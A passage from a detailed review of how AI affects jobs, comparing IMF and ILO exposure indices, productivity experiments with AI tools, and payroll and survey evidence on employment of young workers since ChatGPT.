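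The totals differ partly because the IMF's index measures the overlap between AI and the abilities a job needs, whereas the ILO's measures how far AI could automate each task. A judge needs to read and reason, which AI can do in some form, but few people would say that AI could conduct a trial. The same applies to many well-paid jobs. Professionals and managers are almost entirely in the IMF's high-exposure groups. In the ILO's index, family doctors (0.29) and secondary school teachers (0.30) are "not exposed", and chief executives (0.38) have only "minimal exposure". Professionals and managers hold about 40% of British jobs, so the difference in how the two indexes classify them probably explains much of the gap between the totals for rich countries.

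Unlike the IMF, the ILO uses fixed cut-offs, so its total can rise or fall as AI changes, as it did between 2023 and 2025. The ILO also looks only at generative AI, while the IMF's index covers all ten applications.

Part of the gap for poor countries arises because the IMF and ILO group countries differently. The IMF's low-income group includes Vietnam, Nigeria and Bangladesh, which the World Bank counts as lower-middle-income. The ILO uses four income groups, with a separate one for lower-middle-income countries, where its estimate is 20%. Comparing the IMF's 26% directly with the ILO's 11% therefore exaggerates the disagreement.

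A third common method measures time saved. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues introduced it in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a study of the United States. They count a task as exposed if access to a large language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half. For example, if a translator takes an hour to draft a page, the task is exposed if a model's help would cut that to 30 minutes or less. They also had GPT-4 rate tasks, and its ratings closely matched those of human raters, which encouraged others, including the ILO, to use models for much of the scoring. The rubric is easier to interpret than an overlap of abilities, because in principle researchers could test it by timing people as they work. But like the IMF's exposure score, it does not distinguish a tool that helps the translator from one that replaces her.

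### Whose jobs are exposed

Both organisations find that women are more exposed than men in most places. In the ILO's index, 4.7% of women's jobs worldwide and 2.4% of men's are in the top gradient. In high-income countries the figures are 9.6% and 3.5%. Women are more exposed mainly because they hold most clerical jobs, and the gap is smaller in low-income countries, where there are fewer such jobs. The two-to-one ratio in the 2025 edition of the Safety Report fits the ILO's world figures, but the ratio in high-income countries is closer to three to one.

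The IMF's results look less one-sided. Women are more likely than men to have jobs with high exposure in the United States (68% of women and 51% of men) and Brazil (52% and 32%). India is an exception (24% and 28%) because many women there work in agriculture. But women's exposed jobs are split about equally between high and low complementarity, so Cazzaniga and colleagues conclude that women face both greater risks and greater opportunities.

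That conclusion depends heavily on professional jobs, which include teaching and nursing. The ILO scores primary school teachers (0.26) and nurses (0.25) too low to count as exposed. If the ILO is right, AI will change these jobs less than the IMF's method implies, and the opportunities will be smaller. The risk to clerical workers appears in both indices, so that half of the IMF's conclusion is better supported.

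The IMF also finds that exposure rises with education and pay, unlike in earlier waves of automation, which mostly affected people in the middle. In most of the six countries that Pizzinelli and colleagues studied in detail, about 90% of graduates have highly exposed jobs. The jobs at greatest risk of replacement are spread fairly evenly across the income scale, while those that AI is likely to complement are concentrated at the top. In Britain, more than half of graduates have jobs with high exposure and high complementarity, compared with 17% of people who left education after middle school. If AI affects jobs in this way, it would widen pay inequality.

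However, this result comes partly from the method. Education and training is one of the six components of θ, so graduate jobs automatically score higher. Across occupations, the correlation between exposure and complementarity is weakly positive, at 0.17. It fell to −0.21 when Pizzinelli and colleagues left out the education component, and rose to 0.41 when they left out physical conditions instead. They reasonably see these checks as evidence that the components capture different things. But the checks also show that whether exposed jobs tend to be protected depends on which components the researchers chose to include.

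### How reliable the scores are

People assessed only a small share of the tasks in the ILO's index, although its use of real workers and a very long task list makes its method sound more solid than the IMF's. Gmyrek calls the index "a tool grounded in real-world jobs" in the launch notice published by eTrade for all, an initiative on digital trade in developing countries. Survey respondents rated about a tenth of the Polish tasks, and experts reviewed 2%. Half of the respondents had never used generative AI, and another quarter used it only a few times a year. For 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own jobs.

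Language models supplied the remaining scores. GPT-4o and Gemini agreed closely once they had seen the human scores, with a correlation of 0.96. But because both had seen the same scores, they may share the same errors. Their agreement shows that the method is consistent, but it is only weak evidence that the method is accurate.

Small errors matter because many occupations are close to a cut-off. Translators have a mean score of 0.59, and general secretaries and bank tellers 0.58. A rise of 0.02 would put all three in the top gradient. When tested on new tasks, the ILO's scoring model was off by 0.05 to 0.07 on average. Many of these errors will cancel out across an occupation's tasks, but if the model consistently scores office work slightly too low, the 3.3% is too low as well.

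Every score also depends on the AI available when it was made. The ILO describes its estimates as a snapshot from the start of 2025, made with models that were current in late 2024. According to figures the UN panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, agents could by July 2026 handle tasks six to more than twenty times as long as at the start of 2025. The ILO's mean score for software developers, 0.53, is therefore probably out of date. Work that depends on hands or physical presence may have changed much less.

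The ILO gives all tasks in an occupation equal weight because its lists do not record how often people do them. If drafting were one of five tasks on the list for the hypothetical translators, it would count for a fifth of their job instead of 60%. The IMF's index is better here because it weights abilities by how common and important they are. Its weak point is θ, because whether society will insist on a human judge or pilot is a guess about attitudes, which could change as people get used to AI. Cazzaniga and colleagues note that a low-income country with few doctors might welcome medical advice from AI that a richer country would reject.

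Both methods assume that people with the same job title do the same work everywhere. The IMF takes its job descriptions from the United States. Pizzinelli and colleagues argue that an occupation's essential tasks vary little between countries, and that different equipment usually means a different job title. For instance, a factory worker who uses little machinery counts as a labourer rather than a machine operator.

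In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) compared skills surveys from 46 countries. They found that workers in developing countries do considerably fewer non-routine analytical tasks, such as solving unfamiliar problems, than workers with the same job titles in rich countries, even in highly exposed occupations. Since generative AI mainly affects these tasks, they conclude that standard indices systematically overestimate exposure in developing countries. The criticism applies to the ILO's 2025 index, whose development Gmyrek also led, and more strongly to the IMF's.

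Neither index accounts for cost. A firm will not buy software to replace a clerk if installing and supervising it costs more than the clerk's wages. The indices also do not allow for missing internet connections, customers who want to deal with a person, or new tasks that AI might create. Gmyrek and colleagues doubt, for example, that many viewers want an avatar to read the evening news, or that banks will soon leave mortgage decisions entirely to AI.

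According to Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, reviewed twelve other indices and found that risk scores vary widely with the task data and how researchers measure what AI can do. In the studies that focus on generative AI, however, clerical, professional and managerial jobs are consistently the most exposed. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that the index behind the IMF's figures was positively correlated with most of the others they compared it with. It was negatively correlated with one by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, although Pizzinelli's team had to reconstruct that index from its published description.

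The ILO and IMF researchers answer most of these objections by saying that they measure potential. Gmyrek and colleagues write that their figures show exposure rather than actual effects on employment, and call them an upper threshold for what would happen if firms adopted the technology fully. Cazzaniga and colleagues state that their framework leaves out the speed and costs of adoption. This is a good answer to anyone who reads 40% as a forecast of job losses, but a weaker one to the objections about scoring, because a study can measure potential inaccurately. The ILO's figure is also an upper limit only for the AI of early 2025, since better models can automate more tasks.

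The indices are more useful for comparing occupations than for counting jobs. Under both methods, clerks are more exposed than cleaners, and rich countries are more exposed than poor ones. Quite large errors in the scores would probably not change either finding, but they would change the job totals.

### How the Safety Report uses the figures

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report describes the IMF's 60% as the share of jobs that "could be affected" by AI. This is true, but it suggests that the other 40% could not be. Under a median cut-off, those jobs are simply less exposed than the typical occupation, and AI might still change many of them.

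The 2026 edition says "highly exposed" instead, which is closer to the IMF's own label. The IMF means that the occupation ranks in the upper half for exposure, but most readers will still take "highly" to mean that AI could do a large part of the work. Both editions use the same count from January 2024. AI improved a great deal between the editions, but even a recalculated count would not have reflected this unless workers had changed occupations or some occupations had overtaken others in the ranking.

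An assessment that leads with the IMF also leads with the higher count. The ILO's total for rich countries is 34%. The gap is even larger for the jobs most open to replacement, which matter most in an assessment of risk. The IMF puts 33% of jobs in advanced economies in its group with high exposure and low complementarity. The ILO puts 17.3% of jobs in high-income countries in its top two gradients, and the top gradient alone includes 3.5% of men's jobs and 9.6% of women's. Readers who saw these figures side by side would learn that expert estimates of how many jobs are at serious risk differ severalfold, even before accounting for whether firms will adopt the technology.

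Neither organisation has replaced its index since. In January 2026 the IMF turned to the skills employers ask for. Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, used the same categories of exposure and complementarity to study employment in American regions where demand for AI skills had grown. Georgieva (2026), the IMF's managing director, presented the research in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* and reported that one in ten job postings in advanced economies lists at least one new skill. The older number still makes the headlines. SunStar, a Philippine newspaper, titled its report on her article *40% of jobs exposed to AI-driven change*.

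The ILO's March 2026 study applied the 2025 scores to detailed surveys from 50 countries. It put exposure at about 32% of employment in high-income countries and 15% in low-income ones, compared with 34% and 11% in the earlier global estimate. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler also separated jobs that AI might automate, which are much more common in rich countries, from those it might assist, which are spread more evenly. But in poorer countries, workers whose jobs AI could automate usually have internet access, while many of those it could help do not. A single exposure percentage hides this difference, which may matter more for a poor country than the total.

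## Experiments on worker productivity

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do in a job, while experiments measure how using it changes people's output. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that productivity usually rises by 20–60% in controlled studies, where researchers set the tasks, and by 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. They rely mainly on *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and three colleagues. Three of the five researchers are ILO staff who wrote in a personal capacity.

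### The early studies

The assessments' main workplace example is customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 support agents for a company that sells business software. The company introduced a chat assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. The assistant ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and suggested replies that agents could edit or ignore. It raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novices. In the version published in 2025, the average gain is 15%, and the gain for less skilled and less experienced agents is 30%.

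Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that during outages, when the assistant stopped making suggestions, agents were still more productive than before they first had it. They had probably learned something from using it.

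Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, took 55.8% less time than those without it. At that rate, a programmer could do more than twice as many such jobs in a day.

In the same year, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing assignments of 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases and delicate emails. Those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time and got grades about 18% higher. But according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, more than two thirds of the ChatGPT group submitted its text unchanged. In the trial, this counted as higher productivity, but an employer might conclude that it no longer needs a writer for such work.

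The 20–60% range mixes measures of time and output, which are not interchangeable. A worker who finishes a task in 20% less time produces 25% more per hour, and one who finishes it in 60% less time produces 150% more. Few researchers measure the value of the output. Of the 14 programming studies in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), nine measured completion time, four counted commits (saved changes to code) and one counted lines of code.

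The workplace range rests on limited evidence. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues covers five field experiments, including the customer support study, which was a staged rollout rather than a randomised trial. Another, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combines randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Across 4,867 developers, access to a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

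The other three results fit the range of 15% to 30% less well. More than 7,000 office workers at 66 firms spent 31% less time on email once they regularly used Microsoft's assistant, but they did not produce more documents. Advice from GPT-4 had no average effect on the performance of 640 small businesses in Kenya. In a telemarketing firm, software that screened customers helped skilled sales agents and slowed the less skilled, who were left with the harder calls. Bengio and colleagues mention outliers, but only two of these five results are clearly within that range.

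### Newer tools, with some weak and negative results

These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, even when the results were published recently. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that the Chinese company Alibaba ran in January and February 2024. Alibaba randomly chose about half of 5,940 recently hired support agents to receive an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Access to the assistant shortened chats by only 1.1%. Customers gave these agents slightly higher ratings but returned with the same problem just as often.

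Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, which partly explains the small effect. But Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would have shortened chats by just 4.2%. The assistant also could not change which refunds or exchanges the company allowed agents to offer.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a second Alibaba trial, run in August 2024 with 647 workers. An AI agent handled the eligible chats itself, and workers in the treatment group supervised it. Alibaba extended the system to all workers the day after the trial ended. Its software had gone from suggesting replies to running conversations in about seven months, so results from the first trial may not apply to the later system.

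The best-known negative result comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by METR, which evaluates AI capabilities. METR asked 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks from open-source projects, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI models from the first half of 2025 (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

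METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. Finding people willing to work without AI gets harder as it becomes more useful. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged developers from taking part.

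Coding agents, which can write and run programs with little supervision, seem to have larger effects, but most of the evidence is not from randomised trials. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill and two colleagues (2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of two such tools in early 2026. Engineers who adopted them merged an estimated 24% more code changes per day than they would have without them (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, and the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of them.

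*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* compares three generations of AI coding tools using data on more than 100,000 developers. The cumulative increase in commits is 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also have interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents. The increase corresponding to that 180% is only 50% for the number of projects and 30% at a later stage on the way to released software. This is what one would expect if people still have to decide what to build and check that it works. If writing code were half the work of a release, even writing it instantly could only double the number of releases.

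Agents are also spreading quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, reports that the number of active users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The early studies describe a way of using AI that is becoming less typical. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, a trial that ended in August 2026, researchers gave employees of an Indian IT firm either no AI, a weaker model or a choice of models that included stronger ones. That design can separate the effect of better models from the effect of having AI.

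### How demand determines the number of jobs

Suppose a support company employs 100 agents who each resolve 1,000 issues a month. AI makes them 25% more productive, so each now resolves 1,250. The number of agents the company needs is:

workers needed = 100 × (1 + growth in demand) ÷ 1.25

| Growth in demand | Issues per month | Agents needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110,000 | 88 | −12 |
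| 25% | 125,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 40% | 140,000 | 112 | +12 |

The same productivity gain can therefore remove 12 jobs or add 12. If labour is the company's only cost and it passes the whole saving on to clients, its price falls by 20%, because 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. Employment rises only if the lower price increases demand for the company's work by more than 25%. Economists call this response the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of one, clients' total spending doesn't change and employment stays the same.

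Productivity trials do not measure how much demand rises when a service becomes cheaper, and the effect probably varies a lot between industries. People contact customer support when something goes wrong, so cheaper support may not bring many more enquiries. Cheaper software could bring far more work, since many organisations want programs they cannot currently afford.

One firm can also grow by taking business from another. If the company wins its extra 40,000 issues from a rival that also had 100 agents but has no AI, the rival now needs only 60. A study of the company alone would find that employment rose by 12, but the two firms together now employ 172 people instead of 200.

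Higher productivity does not necessarily raise wages. Even if a company needs more customer support agents, it may not have to pay them more, because novices with the AI assistant can do work that used to require experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that their data do not cover wages, overall demand for labour or the skills of the people the firm hired. They add that firms might respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them, or by developing AI that replaces them.

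### Automating expert and novice tasks

Bengio and colleagues write that automating the expert part of a job lowers its pay but opens it to more people, and that automating the easy part does the reverse. They draw this from *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025). The paper's argument starts from the fact that a job combines tasks of different difficulty, and a worker has to be able to do every task that isn't automated.

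Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but with opposite results. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the more demanding part, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting and stocking. Autor and Thompson report these changes in the United States:

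| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To test the idea on 303 occupations, they compared official descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018 to identify which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They scored a task's expertise by its vocabulary, on the theory that specialised work uses rare words that occur mostly in one field. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to have falling relative wages and growing employment, and those that lost inexpert tasks tended to have the reverse. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with employment growing in occupations that gained tasks and shrinking in those that lost them.

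Another possible explanation is that the number of accounting clerks fell because employers needed only so much bookkeeping, and not because fewer people could do the harder work. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming an elasticity of demand above one, but they acknowledge that it is plausible. Their data also end in 2018, before chatbots. An exposure score cannot distinguish the two kinds of clerk, so the finding is a good reason not to infer wages from exposure. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do both the expert and the simple tasks in a job, because the argument depends on people still being needed for some of the work.

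### Do gains for novices narrow pay gaps?

Many of the trials support the idea that AI narrows the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, ChatGPT halved the initial inequality in performance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a trial with 758 management consultants. On tasks the model could do well, below-average performers improved by 43% and above-average performers by 17%. At Alibaba, access to the assistant raised the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth of agents by 0.81 points on a five-point scale, while those of the top fifth fell by 0.28. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted the routines of the best agents, who took longer to return to each customer while handling several chats at once.

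The pattern weakens or reverses when tasks are open-ended or the AI is unreliable. On a consulting problem that GPT-4 handled badly, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer, and the skill gap did not narrow. In Kenya, where the average effect was zero, revenue rose 15% for the stronger entrepreneurs and fell 8% for the weaker ones. The weaker ones tended to follow generic advice, such as cutting prices, while the stronger ones picked out ideas that suited their business, such as finding another source of power for blackouts. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that the effect on inequality is unclear, and note that over 70% of the experiments use simple, well-defined tasks.

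Skill with AI may become a source of inequality. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had participants teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. The ability to get useful answers from the model and check them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who were bad at this gained little or did worse.

Trials inside firms also include only workers whom the firm has hired and kept, so they leave out most of the people who matter for inequality. Suppose a firm pays six experienced agents $24 an hour and four novices $16. With AI, the novices improve and their pay rises to $20, but the firm now needs only two of them. The pay gap inside the firm has halved, but two novices have lost their jobs. A trial that followed only the remaining eight agents would show only the reduction in inequality.

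Cruces et al. (2026) argue in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* that firms hire people with similar levels of education, so workplace studies can miss differences between education groups. To avoid part of this problem, they recruited 1,174 adults outside firms. AI helped all participants work on a business problem, and less educated people gained substantially more. This makes it less likely that the narrowing of productivity gaps is just a product of whom firms employ. But when participants then worked without AI, education still affected how well they did.

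The trials measure performance, not wages, so they do not show that pay gaps will narrow. Novices who perform better only while they have the tool may have little power to demand higher pay, since an employer can give the same tool to someone else. Pay could also become more equal because experienced workers earn less, which Autor and Thompson's findings suggest can happen when automation takes over expert tasks. The evidence for smaller performance gaps on well-defined tasks is fairly good, but showing that pay gaps also shrink would require wage and hiring records, including those for junior workers whom firms may no longer recruit.

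## Employment and wage records since ChatGPT

Experiments measure how AI changes a worker's output, but only job and pay records can show how employers respond. In the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues called the early records mixed. They reported no link between AI and total employment, but falling employment among young people in jobs exposed to AI. These findings are largely compatible because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. It is harder to tell whether AI caused the fall.

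### Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs

OpenAI released ChatGPT to much of the world at once in November 2022, so researchers have no unaffected economy to use as a comparison. Most instead rank occupations by their exposure to AI and check whether employment has since grown more slowly in the more exposed ones.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start).

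The 19% is the gap in employment between more exposed and less exposed jobs, not the share of jobs lost. Nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The method can also count the same person twice. Suppose each group has 100 workers, and ten young people who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The groups then have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18%, although total employment is unchanged. In the ADP records, total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, while employment in every older age group grew, by as much as 11% for people aged 35–40.

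The comparison assumes that employment in both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Anything else that hurt office jobs more than jobs on building sites or in care homes after 2022 will look like an effect of AI. As a check, researchers look at older workers in the same occupations, since other causes, such as a fall in demand for software, should affect programmers of all ages. In the ADP data, employment of people aged 35–49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%, much as it did in other jobs.

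An ordinary hiring freeze can also produce this age pattern. For example, a firm might have 20 programmers aged 22–25, of whom five turn 26 each year, and normally hire five graduates a year. If it stops hiring for a year, for whatever reason, its youngest group shrinks by a quarter and its older group grows, even though nobody has lost a job.

### What the payroll records show

The study follows firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021, which employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed. Base pay changed similarly in both groups, but the records exclude bonuses and shares, which make up more of the pay in highly exposed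 jobs.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic classifies conversations by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the chatbot. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over. An increase of one standard deviation in this kind of use was associated with about 10% lower employment among 22–25-year-olds, and the association weakened with age. Collaborative use was not associated with such a decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that high interest rates or remote work would not be expected to produce this pattern. But the work people can hand to a chatbot may also be the easiest for firms to cut or send abroad.

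The headline figure in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* has changed from 13% to 16% to 19%, but the last figure uses a different measure. The August 2025 version, which the Safety Report cites, found a 13% relative decline after adjusting for shocks to individual firms, and a later version put this at 16%. The 19% figure is the raw gap, without that adjustment. The raw gap in the original data was 15%, so it has grown by four percentage points.

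The raw gap is now the preferred measure because it requires no modelling choices, but it does not adjust for shocks to particular firms. The adjusted estimates have become less stable, although the headline results alone suggest that the evidence is stronger. An appendix repeats one of the earlier adjusted comparisons with newer data and improved occupation codes. The estimated decline for the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from about 11% to 5% and is no longer statistically significant, while the decline for the next fifth grew from 10% to 12%.

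### Why total employment can look stable

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment. It used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Consistent with this, employment across all ages in the ADP payroll sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

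This is consistent with the large gap for young workers, who are less than 10% of the ADP sample. In 2022, 57% of them had jobs in the more exposed group, so young people in exposed jobs are about 5% of all workers. If their employment is 19% lower than it would have been, total employment is only about 1% lower, even if none of those affected found other work. A national study could easily miss a change of that size.

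The ADP totals also make the economy look stronger than it was. The sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, and its employment grew faster than in national statistics. The data are more reliable for showing which groups of workers fell behind others than for showing that few jobs disappeared.

### Comparing people who use AI with people who do not

Exposure measures where people could use AI, but actual use varies widely. In an early US Census Bureau survey, reported use ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 global survey in which 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling up AI agents in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with them.

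The most detailed evidence on actual AI use is from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with the national statistics office to survey workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support staff, journalists and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024, and the researchers linked their answers to official monthly records of hours and earnings.

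Chatbot users whose employers encouraged use earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they already did so before ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how much each group's pay changed. For example, if both groups' pay rose 5% between November 2022 and December 2024, the estimated effect would be zero. They found average effects close to zero for both pay and hours, and can rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

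Smaller effects remain possible. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported average time savings of 3%. If employers had passed on half of that as higher pay, wages would have risen by 1.5%, which is too small an effect for the newer estimates to rule out. The Danish evidence is therefore strong against large early effects on users' pay, but it can't show whether workers receive a share of modest productivity gains.

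Young people's employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, including software development and customer support, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Early-career workers made up about 8% of the exposed workforce, and this share dropped by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. The largest effect consistent with the data is a third of a percentage point at workplaces that encouraged use. Since 43% of workplaces did so, chatbot adoption there could explain at most 0.14 points, or just under a quarter of the drop.

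Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, compared with 8% of users elsewhere. Most users who saved time spent it on other work. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. People often change occupation for better pay, so chatbots may explain little of this difference.

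Comparing users with non-users will understate the effect of AI if firms without it stop recruiting because they expect the technology to improve, or because they lose business to rivals that use it. The authors consider large spillovers unlikely, partly because 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings, but that figure leaves out people who were never hired. The records also end in December 2024, before coding agents were common.

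American evidence, unlike the Danish, links AI adoption to lower employment among young and junior workers. In the payroll data, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where they use it least. A résumé study by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum (2025) compared firms that advertised jobs for generative AI specialists with firms that did not. From 2023, junior employment at the firms that advertised these jobs fell relative to the others. Recruiting a specialist is a bigger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot, which may explain why the results differ from Denmark's. But firms that recruit AI specialists may differ from other firms in ways that affect junior hiring.

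Bouke Klein Teeselink's *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), the British study of junior hiring cited in the 2026 edition, compares firms by their exposure to AI, not by whether they adopted it. Its result matches the American pattern, but it does not show whether the firms that slowed their hiring were using AI.

### Freelance work

Effects should appear sooner among freelancers, because a client can just not place the next order. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2023) studied one online platform and found that four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. If the number of writers stayed the same, pay per job must have fallen by about 3%.

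Ole Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. Slow causes such as changes in education are unlikely to have affected writers and programmers so differently within months. Freelance platforms therefore provide some of the clearest evidence that AI replaces certain kinds of work. However, they are a poor guide to how much of that work employers will replace with AI, since firms can give employees other tasks and dismissing them is often expensive.

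### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that unemployment risk in these jobs began rising too early for generative AI to be the main cause. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk in each occupational group. The risk is normally 20–80% lower in highly exposed work, such as computing, than in the least exposed work, such as construction. This gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. Exposed workers' risk rose before ChatGPT's release and then levelled off, although AI use kept spreading.

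This is good evidence against a wave of AI layoffs, but weaker evidence about young people whom firms did not hire, because someone who has never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, as Frank and colleagues acknowledge. Unemployment risk was also unusually low in early 2022, after the pandemic, and later rose to near pre-pandemic levels, so part of the rise was a return to normal.

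Their second analysis is more directly relevant to the payroll finding. It covers more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and compares graduates at the same number of months after finishing their degrees. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than the classes of 2013 to 2020, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. They also got a smaller share of well-paid jobs, which suggests a weak market for graduates in general.

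Another of their results, that recent graduates who entered exposed jobs seemed to take longer to find them, is fragile because the data for these classes cover less time. When the researchers compared all classes over a 12-month window, the 2023 graduates who entered exposed jobs still found them faster than their classmates found other jobs. Using course syllabi, they also found that, after ChatGPT's release, graduates who had studied more AI-exposed skills found work sooner. This is weak evidence about what students should learn now, because the differences are small and the syllabi end in 2017.

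Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed jobs were changing before ChatGPT. They estimate that employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs early in the pandemic. It had returned to about its 2018–19 level by November 2022, and had fallen another 17 points by mid-2026. They argue that if firms had only been correcting for pandemic hiring, the decline should have stopped at the 2018–19 level. Frank and colleagues reply that a steadily widening gap, with no sudden break in November 2022, fits causes that began earlier. The two groups largely agree on the timing but disagree about whether the same forces drove the decline before and after ChatGPT.

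Official employer records show a sharper break. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by L. C. Tucker, compares industries within states. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22–24-year-olds fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI and stayed stable in less exposed ones. The fall came mainly from a drop in hiring that began immediately. Tucker found a similar association in most sectors, but also some evidence of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic.

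The immediate drop fits ChatGPT's release date, but few firms could have reorganised their work around a new chatbot within three months. Firms might have stopped recruiting because they expected better AI, but in an experiment that Frank and colleagues cite, employers who saw evidence of what AI could do changed their beliefs about automation but not their hiring plans.

Job advertisements give more support to the view that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues used language models to score the tasks in 9.4 million American postings for exposure to AI. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. According to Frank and colleagues, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found that postings for exposed jobs began to fall behind before ChatGPT. Junior and senior postings fell at similar rates, which does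 not fit the idea that AI replaced beginners first.

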